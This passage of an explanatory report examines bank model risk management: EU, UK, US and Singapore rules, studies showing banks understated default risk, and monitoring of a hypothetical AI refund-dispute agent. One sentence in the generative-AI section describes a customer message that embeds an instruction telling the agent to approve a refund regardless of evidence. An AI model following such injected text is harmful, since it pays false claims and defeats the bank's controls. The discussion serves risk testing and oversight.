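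Singapore has guidelines that cover only AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial regulator, issued the final version on October 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. Before they were final, Fintech News Singapore reported that they would also cover agentic AI, which the US agencies left out.

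Expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls from October 2028. The draft also covered whether institutions have the skills and capacity to use AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Two years gives small firms time to hire, but banks will have replaced many of their current AI systems by then.

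### Human judgment in EU law

Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank that rates borrowers with a statistical model to add human judgment and oversight. Staff must review the model's ratings, look for errors caused by its weaknesses and consider relevant information it leaves out. The bank must document how it combines their judgment with the model's results.

Under Article 172, a bank must specify when staff may override a rating and who may approve it. It must record each override and the person responsible, then analyze how the overridden loans perform, both overall and for each person. This is stricter than anything US supervisors asked for, even in 1997. The analysis by person can reveal one officer's favors to friends, which another officer's good judgment can offset in an overall average.

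Individual officers often have too few overrides for this analysis to reveal much. If 20 officers share the imaginary bank's 300 low-side overrides equally, each has 15 loans and about one expected default. Except in extreme cases, the bank would need several years of records to judge any one officer.

The European Central Bank explains how it applies these rules in its guide to internal models. A July 2025 revision added expectations for machine learning, including that banks justify a model's extra complexity. Banks must follow the articles the guide explains, but the guide itself is not binding.

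### When a supervisor must approve the model

Banks in the EU and the UK need a supervisor's permission before using their own credit models to set capital, because a bank gains directly from a model that makes its loans look safe.

Suppose the imaginary bank has permission to use its scorecard in this way. The Basel Committee's formula for personal loans converts the average default rate into the rate expected in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. Reserves cover average losses, and capital covers the rest. An average rate of 2% gives a bad-year rate of 12.3%, and an average of 1% gives 9.1%. With 6,000 loans and a loss of $10,000 on each default, the bank needs

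6,000 × $10,000 × (12.3% − 2%) = $6.2 million

if it estimates an average default rate of 2%, and

6,000 × $10,000 × (9.1% − 1%) = $4.9 million

if it estimates 1%. The lower estimate saves $1.3 million in capital whether or not it is correct.

Under guidance, a bank can start using the lower estimate, though a supervisor may object later. Where the bank needs permission, the higher requirement applies until it persuades the supervisor. The bank must also apply again for material changes. If it stops meeting the EU's conditions, it must submit a plan to return to compliance or show that the effect is immaterial, and the supervisor can demand more capital or withdraw permission.

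The UK keeps its model risk guidance separate from permission to use internal models. In April 2026, six days after the US agencies replaced their guidance, the PRA said in the *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) that SS1/23's expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval". A bank that gets permission for the first time has 12 months to meet them. The PRA described this in *LIAF01/26* (2026) as a clarification of existing policy.

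Gerken and Wallis (2025) wrote in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to UK banks, that the quality of the models banks submit would be an important test of whether their model risk management had improved. A bank with weak reviewers can therefore expect trouble with its applications, even though compliance with SS1/23 is not a condition of approval.

Permission covers only a small share of a bank's models. It does not apply to a scorecard used only to decide who gets a loan, or to most models for loan-loss reserves. Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption would not have needed permission either, because it affected an internal limit and not the bank's capital requirement. US banks have also needed approval to use their own VaR models for capital, so the US choice of 2026 mainly concerns the other models.

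### Binding duties or discretion

The case for binding duties is that managers may otherwise resist challenge, because it costs the business money before it saves any. A duty backed by a penalty gives managers their own reason to accept challenge and gives reviewers a rule to cite. It also lets supervisors act on a missing check before anyone can prove harm. US agencies mostly gave up that ability in 2026.

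The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies defend discretion by arguing that a similar model can pose different risks at two banks, and that practices that work at one may fail at the other. Rules that specify methods also go out of date. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms said at meetings in late 2025 that validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread.

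Getting permission is also slow. The PRA has sped up its process for credit models, but its targets are still six months for a material change and 18 months for a first application, and they apply only to complete applications. The review period keeps a bad model out of use, but it also delays the replacement of a model that has stopped working. A bank can hold extra capital while it waits, but it has little incentive to do so voluntarily.

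International banks also complain that they must satisfy several regimes at once. Firms at the Bank of England's meetings said that differences between the UK, the US and the EU raised their costs and slowed their use of AI. The same firms supported the UK's approach, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. They may have been polite because they were speaking to their own regulator, but they were also free to ask for looser rules. Their support suggests that banks can accept firm expectations when they may choose how to meet them.

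Nobody seems to have measured whether banks under binding rules catch failing models sooner than banks under guidance. A fair comparison would be difficult, since the banks also differ in their loans, the economies they operate in and how closely supervisors watch them. The PRA's findings are a reason to expect only modest gains from binding rules, because a bank that misclassifies its AI models under guidance could do the same under a law.

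The arguments for discretion are strongest for tests and review intervals, which depend on the model. They are much weaker for duties that suit almost any model, such as naming an accountable person, recording overrides and showing results with and without an adjustment. These duties also take little time. If the imaginary bank's officers spent five minutes recording the reason for each of their 540 overrides, it would take them 45 hours a year.

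## Evidence from studies and inspections of many banks

Single cases such as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cannot show how often reviewers catch a bad model, but supervisors and researchers have also studied larger groups of banks. They have compared firms after a crisis, checked banks' default estimates against actual defaults, and sent inspectors to re-examine models that banks had already validated.

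### Firms that did better and worse in 2007

In the autumn of 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms, then met their senior managers. Some of these firms had suffered heavy losses linked to US subprime mortgages, while others had largely avoided such losses. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) describes what the more successful firms had done differently.

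Most of the losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by a pool of other debts, here largely subprime mortgage securities. Investors in the "super-senior" part of a CDO lose money only after those below them have lost everything, and rating agencies gave this part their top grade. Some firms had no valuation model of their own for it. They accepted the rating and assumed the price would be as stable as the prices of top-rated corporate bonds had been. They kept valuing their holdings at or near full price while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

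The firms that fared better had doubted the ratings and built up staff who could judge the underlying loans for themselves. Once the trouble began, they were more likely to test a valuation by selling a small part of the holding to see what price it fetched. Their managers looked at several measures of the same position, including its face value and its profit and loss, and could quickly change assumptions that no longer fitted the market. Some had spotted the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them as much as a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable.

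Much of this resembles effective challenge, although the supervisors describe it mostly as discussion among senior managers, business heads and risk staff. The firms that trusted the ratings had sophisticated ways of assessing credit risk in their other businesses but didn't apply them to CDOs.

The comparison is suggestive but weak evidence. The supervisors picked firms with a range of results and already knew who had lost money when they asked about practices. Managers at the successful firms had an incentive to credit their own judgment. Eleven firms is also a very small sample. Suppose five did well and six did badly, and each had an even chance of following any given practice, regardless of its results. About 6% of practices would appear at four or more of the good firms and at no more than two of the bad ones. Supervisors who asked about 30 practices could expect to find about two such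 patterns by chance.

The Senior Supervisors Group also warned that it had finished its work before the turmoil was over. The worst of the crisis came six months later. Poor results did not always mean that a firm had missed the risk, since some firms had recognized it and decided to accept it.

### Default estimates at German banks

A stronger test is to compare many banks' predictions with what happened. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) did this for corporate loans in Germany, where banks could use their own default models to set capital from 2007 onwards. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose to do so, and they held about half of the loans.

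Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so during the changeover the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own default estimates and others whose requirement did not. It reported estimates for both. Banks had to validate approved models every year and correct any whose estimates did not match actual defaults.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
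|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where the estimate affected capital, it was too low on average in all five years, while for the other loans it was about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. The recession cannot easily explain the difference, because both sets of loans went through the same economy and the error persisted during the recovery.

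Even when two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the estimate that affected capital was 22% to 29% lower than the one that did not. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than reported. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

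Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply marked their estimates down. But in 2010, banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that staff had less incentive to record unfavorable facts about a borrower once a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

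The models whose estimates affected capital were also better at ranking borrowers by risk, so validators who relied on tests of ranking would have been reassured. A yearly comparison with defaults might not have alarmed them either. Suppose a bank has 1,000 such loans and expects 18 defaults, but gets 25. The excess is 1.7 standard deviations, which a validator could attribute to chance. After five such years, the bank has 125 defaults against an expected 90. The excess is now 3.7 standard deviations if defaults are independent, and less if they are not. A bank that assesses each year separately could miss such an error indefinitely.

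The data cover only loans of at least €1.5 million and do not include what the validators wrote. The validators may have missed the problem, or reported it and been overruled. Either way, five years of compulsory annual validation did not correct the estimates.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Large companies often take out syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend a share. Every bank in the syndicate should be estimating the same probability that the company will default. Since 2009, US supervisors have collected these estimates from the largest banks every quarter.

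Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' risk estimates for nearly 15,000 loans with the median estimate for each loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and individual banks showed the same pattern as their capital rose and fell. The gap in reported risk between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by about a third.

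These comparisons do not use actual defaults, so a low estimate is not necessarily wrong. But one bank's estimates move with its capital, which would not be explained by some banks having optimistic managers who might both run short of capital and report low risk. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to loan interest rates, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower.

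Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave substantially different default estimates for the same loans. Only a few banks were consistently high or low, so bias explains only part of the differences. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that loans carried higher interest rates when the banks' models gave more widely differing estimates of their risk. Lenders apparently treated these differences as a sign of risk, as a reviewer might when a benchmark and a scorecard give different results for an applicant.

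Supervisors can make this comparison without waiting for defaults, a great advantage over back-testing. A bank's own validators usually can't make it because they don't see other banks' estimates. The comparison may also stop working if banks know about it. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank might then report the figure it expects other banks to report instead of its own estimate.

### What European inspectors found

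The most thorough outside check of banks' models took place in the euro area. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes a project that began in 2016 and included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The inspectors examined models for calculating capital, which supervisors had already approved and banks were supposed to validate regularly. For credit risk, they chose the most important models.

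The investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 each, and about 30% of the findings were rated severe. Of the investigations that covered models for loans to households and small businesses, 67% had at least one severe finding on the probability of default, and 95% had at least one on the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default, which is harder to estimate.

Many of the findings concerned validation. Every investigation of counterparty risk models, which estimate losses if a trading partner fails, had findings on validation or governance, and 60% had severe ones. In a separate review of practices at 55 banks, the ECB found that validators often lacked suitable tests or numerical limits for back-testing, ranking, stability and overrides. Some banks' validators were not properly independent.

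The ECB could insist on changes because banks needed its permission to use the models. Of the 253 formal decisions that followed, 74% restricted or modified how a bank could use a model. The ECB expected these limits, and model changes it approved during the project, to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a figure for its riskiness and adds up the results. Capital requirements are a percentage of that total. At the basic requirement of 8%, the increase would require about €22 billion in extra capital.

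That is good evidence that banks' own checks had left substantial faults in place, most of which made risk look smaller. The number of findings is less informative than the effect on capital. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules were unclear, so a bank might have done what its previous supervisor wanted. The inspectors also judged whether models met legal requirements, and a model can break a rule and still predict well. Overall, the ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to the limits it had set.

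The bank's own reviewers may have already reported the fault to managers who did nothing, as in Germany, so a finding does not prove that the reviewers missed it.

### Audits of the supervisors

Offices of inspector general (OIGs) independently audit the work of US federal agencies, including those that supervise banks. Several of these offices have examined how well agencies oversee models, including models the agencies use themselves.

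Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and together support more than $5 trillion of them. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both in September 2008, partly because of their modeling. The agency later reported that many of their credit models had "substantially under-predicted credit losses" at the start of that year, and that improvements came only after the companies had bought or guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars in risky loans.

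The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) examined few of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's models closely. FHFA OIG's *Despite FHFA's Recognition of Significant Risks* (2020) counted 120 high-risk models at the two companies. Examiners had completed in-depth examinations of 24 in six years. At that rate, examining all 120 would take 30 years. They finished fewer than half of the examinations in the planned year.

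The examiners in charge blamed a shortage of staff and said they had been reassured by their reviews of the companies' systems for managing model risk. But they had found deficiencies in those systems too. The agency fairly objected that the count ignored its routine monitoring, though by its own definition only the in-depth examinations are comprehensive.

FHFA OIG's *FHFA Completed Examination Work* (2023), a later audit, was more favorable. It looked at seven models that predict defaults and found that examiners had covered all of them between 2020 and 2022. The examiners criticized some practices but did not restrict any of the models. The auditors called this work sufficient, meaning that examiners had planned, finished and documented it. They did not assess its quality.

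The Federal Reserve expects its staff to follow the 2011 guidance when they build the models for its annual stress tests of large banks. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) found that they followed it only in part. Developers had changed models too late for reviewers to validate the changes, the inventory of models lacked required details, and validation reports did not clearly describe to managers what had limited the reviews. The Federal Reserve's own validators had found other weaknesses the year before. According to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Report Finds Flaws in Fed’s Stress Test Frameworks* (2016), federal auditors again criticized the management of model risk in the stress tests a year later.

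Similar problems have appeared with supervisors' own models. The Federal Reserve OIG (2022) recommended a formal system for tracking reviewers' findings on models the Federal Reserve uses to monitor banks. FHFA OIG's *The Division of Federal Home Loan Bank Regulation Needs to Improve Controls* (2025) called for better controls over the models used by Federal Home Loan Bank supervisors.

These audits test whether people followed a process, so they cannot show how many models were wrong. But they suggest that bad incentives are only part of the problem. The Federal Reserve's modelers had no sales targets to meet or trading limits to avoid, yet they too ran short of time and left changes unchecked.

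Supervisors can also be slow to confirm that a bank has fixed a fault. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined findings from reviews that each covered several large or foreign banks. In most cases, staff finished checking a bank's evidence several months after the bank submitted it. The findings were not specifically about models, but a similar delay on a model finding would leave a bank unsure whether its fix was good enough.

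### Before and after the 2011 guidance

No published study appears to compare how well banks' models performed before and after the 2011 guidance. The existing evidence was gathered for other purposes, and much of it comes from banks that the guidance does not cover.

| Evidence | Period | Relation to the 2011 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Supervisors Group | To the end of 2007 | Before it |
| Behn and colleagues | 2008 to 2012 | German lending, under EU rules |
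| Plosser and Santos | April 2010 to September 2013 | First 4 of 14 quarters before it |
| ECB | Project began in 2016 | Euro-area banks, under EU rules |

The US study of syndicated loans comes closest, but its sample grew from nine banks to fifteen during the study, so a change in the average could reflect the new banks. It does show that banks short of capital were still reporting lower risk in a period that fell mostly after the guidance.

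A simple comparison of model performance before and after 2011 would be misleading because the economy was recovering that year and Congress had just required annual stress tests for large banks. If models performed better afterward, nobody could say which change was responsible.

A researcher could learn more by comparing banks supervised by different agencies. The Federal Reserve and the OCC applied the guidance in 2011, but the FDIC did not adopt it until 2017, and then mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. For six years, banks of similar size worked under different guidance depending on their supervisor. If the guidance helped, forecasts should have improved first at banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and later at the larger banks under the FDIC. The comparison would be imperfect because some FDIC banks probably followed the guidance early, and many used few complex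 models.

Researchers could also study the effect of the 2026 guidance by comparing banks just above and below $30 billion in assets, because the agencies consider it most relevant to banks above that threshold. However, few banks are close to the threshold, and the study would need records of their models' performance from before April 2026.

### Why successes stay hidden

Outsiders see only the faults that got through, so they can tell little about how many the reviewers stopped. Suppose that over ten years, developers at one bank build 100 faulty models and reviewers stop 80, while developers at another build 25 and reviewers stop 5. Each bank puts 20 faulty models into use, so their failures may look much the same from outside, even though the first bank's reviewers caught 80% of the faulty models and the second bank's caught 20%.

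The number of faults reviewers find doesn't show how well review works, since a long list could mean sharp reviewers or careless developers. Confidentiality also makes review harder to assess. Plosser and Santos could not name the banks in their sample, and the FHFA OIG blacked out what examiners had criticized about the default models. There are good reasons for this confidentiality. Banks might be less candid with examiners if their answers became public, and news of a serious fault could start a run.

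Despite this secrecy, supervisors can study the question themselves or give researchers access to confidential data under strict conditions. Both the German and the US studies relied on such data.

One useful method is to have a second team review the same models without seeing the first team's reports. Suppose the bank's reviewers found 40 faults and outside inspectors found 30, of which 20 were also on the bank's list. The bank's reviewers had caught 20 of the inspectors' 30 faults, or 67%. If that rate holds for all faults, the total is

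40 × 30 / 20 = 60

and ten faults remain that neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the reviewers' true success rate is probably below 67%.

Supervisors would need a dated record for each model to learn whether warnings lead to action. It would show who raised a concern, how serious it was, what the bank did and how the model's later predictions compared with outcomes. The record should also show how rejected models would have performed, because otherwise reviewers who reject everything would appear to make no mistakes. A bank could keep running a rejected scorecard without using it for decisions and check its predictions against later defaults. If the scorecard would have worked well, the rejection was a false alarm.

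The fairest test of model reviews would be an experiment. Banks now have more freedom to decide which minor models get a full review, so they could pick half of these models at random, review only those, and compare the two groups after a few years. If 10% of the unreviewed models failed and reviews cut that to 5%, a bank would need about 435 models in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The largest banks may have enough models to do this alone, but most would have to pool their results, and a supervisor would be the obvious choice to collect them.

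## Challenge and monitoring of generative and agentic AI in banks

The models in these studies and inspections all estimate a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks now also use generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as issuing refunds. Most of these systems use large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to respond to written instructions. These systems are harder to test before use than a scorecard, and an agent's mistake can reach a customer before any employee sees it.

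### What the federal guidance leaves out

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI. It applies to a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, but not to a language model that writes to the customer about a suspicious payment. The OCC and the other agencies excluded generative and agentic systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Many of these systems would have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because they produce output such as letters, and the agencies define a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates.

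The guidance can cover only part of a process. Suppose the imaginary bank uses a language model to read payslips and pass each applicant's income to the scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model that supplies one of its main inputs. If the language model mistakes a yearly bonus for a monthly one, the applicant's score will be wrong even if reviewers checked the formula carefully. A good reviewer would test the incomes as part of the scorecard's data, but the bank could also treat the payslip reader as outside the scope of the review.

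In April 2026 the agencies said they would "in the near future" ask the public for information on model risk management, especially banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December. Stanley interpreted the agencies as signaling that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance. That is a fair reason not to prescribe tests, but a weaker reason to leave out independence and accountability, which depend much less on how the technology works.

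By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favored lighter oversight of low-risk uses, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a presidential executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes quite simple systems. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance covers the rest. It also says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

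Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to measure themselves against it. Banks will probably do so anyway. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance. But examiners still have only limited power to act on a bank's poor answer.

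Suppose the imaginary bank has an AI agent that handles disputed card payments. A customer writes that she never made a payment, or that the goods never arrived. The agent compares her message with the bank's records and decides whether to refund her. It then transfers any refund and sends her a letter. It handles 10,000 disputes a month.

The OCC sorts sixteen components, including privacy, cybersecurity, vendor risk and independent challenge, into six "pillars". The right-hand column shows how each pillar applies to the dispute agent.

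| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may issue refunds but not close accounts |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Customers lose money, or the bank pays false claims |
| Control | How the bank prevents harmful actions | Staff approve large refunds |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager in card services |
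| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Staff can take over the disputes |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Tests, records and independent challenge |

#### Ranking systems by consequence

The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The simple agent would probably not count as a model under the 2026 guidance because it is rule-based.

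The survey *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (2025) recommends treating all AI models as high-risk by default. The OCC's approach makes better use of scarce reviewers, who would otherwise spend as long on a tool for drafting staff announcements as on the dispute agent. However, it relies on the bank to classify each system correctly and to notice when people start using a system for something else. The UK's PRA has already described banks listing AI models as less complex than they were under the banks' own policies.

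General-purpose systems are harder to challenge and monitor. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, reports that banks are hurrying to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. A scorecard can do only one thing, but an employee can ask a drafting tool rated as low risk to answer a customer's complaint. The rating will then be wrong, even though nobody has changed the software.

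#### Approving actions or watching them

The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene.

If reviewing a dispute properly takes ten minutes, reviewing all 10,000 would take 1,667 hours a month, or about eleven full-time employees, and the agent would save the bank little. At one minute each, one or two employees could do it, but they would probably start to accept whatever the agent proposed. The approval step would then provide very little control, even though it would look strong in the bank's records.

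The OCC suggests matching human involvement to a system's consequences, autonomy and volume, and to how easily the bank can reverse its actions. For example, if 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 disputes involve more than $200, the bank could require human approval for those and let an AI agent settle the rest. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Some customers may split a large claim into several small ones to stay under the limit, so the bank should apply it to each customer's total.

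### State examiners and the calls for firmer rules

State supervisors acted before the OCC did. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI resource on September 16, 2026. It covers state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It includes questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). It also covers generative AI, which federal guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

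State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though many of the largest have national charters and answer to the OCC. The states' coverage complements the federal guidance, which is aimed mainly at large banks. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of it (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

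In September, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Regulators had also begun to worry about AI and financial stability. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts to contain the risks, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

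In the meantime, banks can use an AI risk framework that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop. Its 230 control objectives cover validation, monitoring, vendors and other areas. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says banks should expect state regulators to draw on it. A companion glossary of AI terms should help managers and examiners understand each other, according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*. A small bank that spent only two hours a year on each objective would need 460 hours, about a quarter of one employee's time. Banks complained about this kind of workload under the 2011 guidance, and a long list does not show which few controls matter most for a dispute agent.

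### What reviewers can test before use

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply the 2011 guidance to generative AI. The paper, which seven Wells Fargo employees wrote in their own names, keeps the guidance's three elements of validation and sets out what reviewers should add to each.

The largest loss is in the review of data. Most banks start with a foundation model, a general-purpose system that a developer has trained on vast amounts of text. The paper calls it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of that data, even if the developer were willing to share it. Reviewers can still read published research on the model's weaknesses and check what their bank has added. For the dispute agent, this includes the written instructions, any past disputes the bank used to train it further,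 and the settings that control how much its answers vary.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want reviewers to look for private information in the output, for example by searching for digits in the format of a card number. Reviewers should also try to trick the system into breaking its rules, as someone trying to make it fail would. A loan applicant can lie about income but cannot rewrite a scorecard's formula, whereas a customer's message to the dispute agent could include an instruction to approve the refund regardless of the evidence, and the agent might follow it.

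Some errors are hard to see even when a person reads the output. The paper warns that a model may get the general trend right but the details badly wrong, especially financial figures. For example, a summary that changes a $150 payment to $1,500 can still read well.

The same input can also produce different outputs, so reviewers cannot always reproduce a result. If the agent handles a certain kind of dispute correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer who tries one example once will probably see a correct answer. Running it ten times gives a 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Reviewers did not need to repeat tests this way for a scorecard, because it gives the same applicant the same score every time.

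The Wells Fargo paper makes a good case that the old headings still suit generative AI. It offers a plan for testing, but evidence that such tests catch most serious faults would have to come from banks' experience.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor may update a language model without telling its customers, whereas a scorecard's formula stays the same until someone at the bank changes it. After such an update, the reviewers' approval applies to a system the bank no longer uses. The OCC's framework suggests that the frequency and independence of model risk work may need to reflect a system's reliance on "continuously updated models".

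A contract that requires notice of changes would help, as would the right to stay on the old version for a few months. The bank can also test for changes itself. For example, it could run the agent every night on 500 past disputes for which experienced staff have agreed on the correct decision, and check for drops in the number it gets right, such as from the usual 480 to 468.

Because the disputes were the same on both nights, the bank can look at which answers changed. Suppose 4 went from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 16 or more of the 20 would be for the worse only 0.6% of the time. The bank therefore has good reason to think the agent has deteriorated, and 16 examples to send the vendor. Comparing only the totals, as if the two nights had used different disputes, would give a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, which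 might be chance.

This is much faster than waiting a year for loan defaults, but it detects only changes in the agent. If fraudsters invent a new kind of false claim, the 500 old disputes will not contain it and the agent will keep passing the test. So the bank has to keep adding recent disputes, and staff have to decide the right answer for each.

### Decisions without outcomes

Every loan eventually ends in repayment or default, but most of the agent's decisions have no such clear outcome. If the agent refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up, the bank never learns of the error. If it pays a false claim, the customer has no reason to report it, although a merchant who loses money may object.

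Complaints are a biased guide, as they were with the scorecard, because customers wrongly refused a refund complain far more often than customers wrongly given one. Complaints also come mostly from people with the time and confidence to make them.

Daily refund totals can reveal large changes in the agent's behavior. The agent handles about 330 disputes a day and normally refunds 60% of them, or 198. If the disputes are independent, more than 230 refunds should occur by chance only about once in 20 years. If an update raised the refund rate to 75%, the total would exceed 230 on 98% of days. It would also exceed 230 if a large retailer went bankrupt and hundreds of customers had valid claims, so someone has to look into the cause. The total would not reveal an update that made the agent refuse more valid claims and pay equally many more false ones.

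#### How many disputes staff would have to read

For rarer errors, the bank needs people to read individual cases. The OCC's framework suggests that monitoring should cover infrequent events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, which is a demanding aim. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses one dispute in 1,000, or ten a month, because it misreads a certain kind of bank statement. Staff read a random sample of disputes, and for now assume they recognize every error they see. If they read a fraction f of the month's disputes, the chance that they miss all ten errors is

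(1 − f)¹⁰

| Disputes read each month | Staff time at 10 minutes each | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 33 hours | 18% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 167 hours | 65% |
| 2,600 (26%) | 433 hours | 95% |

With a 2% sample, there is a 30% chance that staff will find no errors in the first six months, by which time the agent will have wrongly refused 60 customers. If staff recognize only half the errors they read, their chance of finding one in a month falls from 18% to about 10%. Even if they read 200 disputes and find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 disputes a month.

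Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a better way to choose cases, in which software groups texts by meaning and reviewers sample from every group. Suppose the software sorts the month's disputes into 20 groups of different sizes and staff read ten from each, for the same total of 200. If the ten errors are all in an unusual group of 50 disputes, the chance of finding at least one rises to 92%. If the errors are spread across ordinary disputes, the grouping hardly helps.

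Staff also have to notice gradual changes in wording. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* gives the example of a model whose emails to customers begin to depart from the wording compliance rules require. A clerk who read ten of these emails a week might notice the change, which the refund count would not show.

### When the agent acts before anyone can override it

A loan officer has time to override the scorecard before the loan is made, but the dispute agent may send money within seconds of deciding. Staff can still reverse the decision, but they may then have to recover money the customer has already spent, or apologize to a customer whose claim was wrongly denied and who has since paid a late fee on another bill.

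The bank can restore the time staff need to intervene by holding each refund for 24 hours. About 200 refunds would then be waiting at any moment, and staff who see an alarm could cancel them all before any money leaves, though honest customers would wait one more day. Without the delay, an employee watching a screen has the authority to intervene but little practical ability to do so, and therefore does not meet the OCC's definition of a human on the loop.

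A delay does not suit tasks such as stopping fraudulent payments, where the money would be gone a day later. The bank can let an agent block a payment immediately but leave a person to decide whether to return the money or close the account. It makes sense for the agent to act alone only on the block, which the bank can easily undo. If the payment was legitimate, the customer can make it later, whereas the bank may never recover stolen money.

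Overrides also become weaker evidence about the system. If staff reverse 40 of the 1,000 large refunds they review, the bank knows the agent's proposals were unacceptable in 4% of large disputes. But it has no comparable rate for the 9,000 small disputes, which staff did not review. To estimate one, it could send staff a random 100 small disputes for approval each month, without telling them which disputes are part of the test.

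### What remains of independence when AI reviews AI

The obvious way to handle the volume is to have another AI system check every dispute. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that some members of IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. IOSCO has noted growing concern about control and accountability.

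An AI reviewer could help staff find more errors in less time than random sampling. If it flags 90% of the agent's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its correct decisions, each month it flags 9 of the 10 errors and about 100 correct decisions. Staff can read all 109 in 18 hours. Reading 200 random disputes a month takes 33 hours and finds an error about once every five months.

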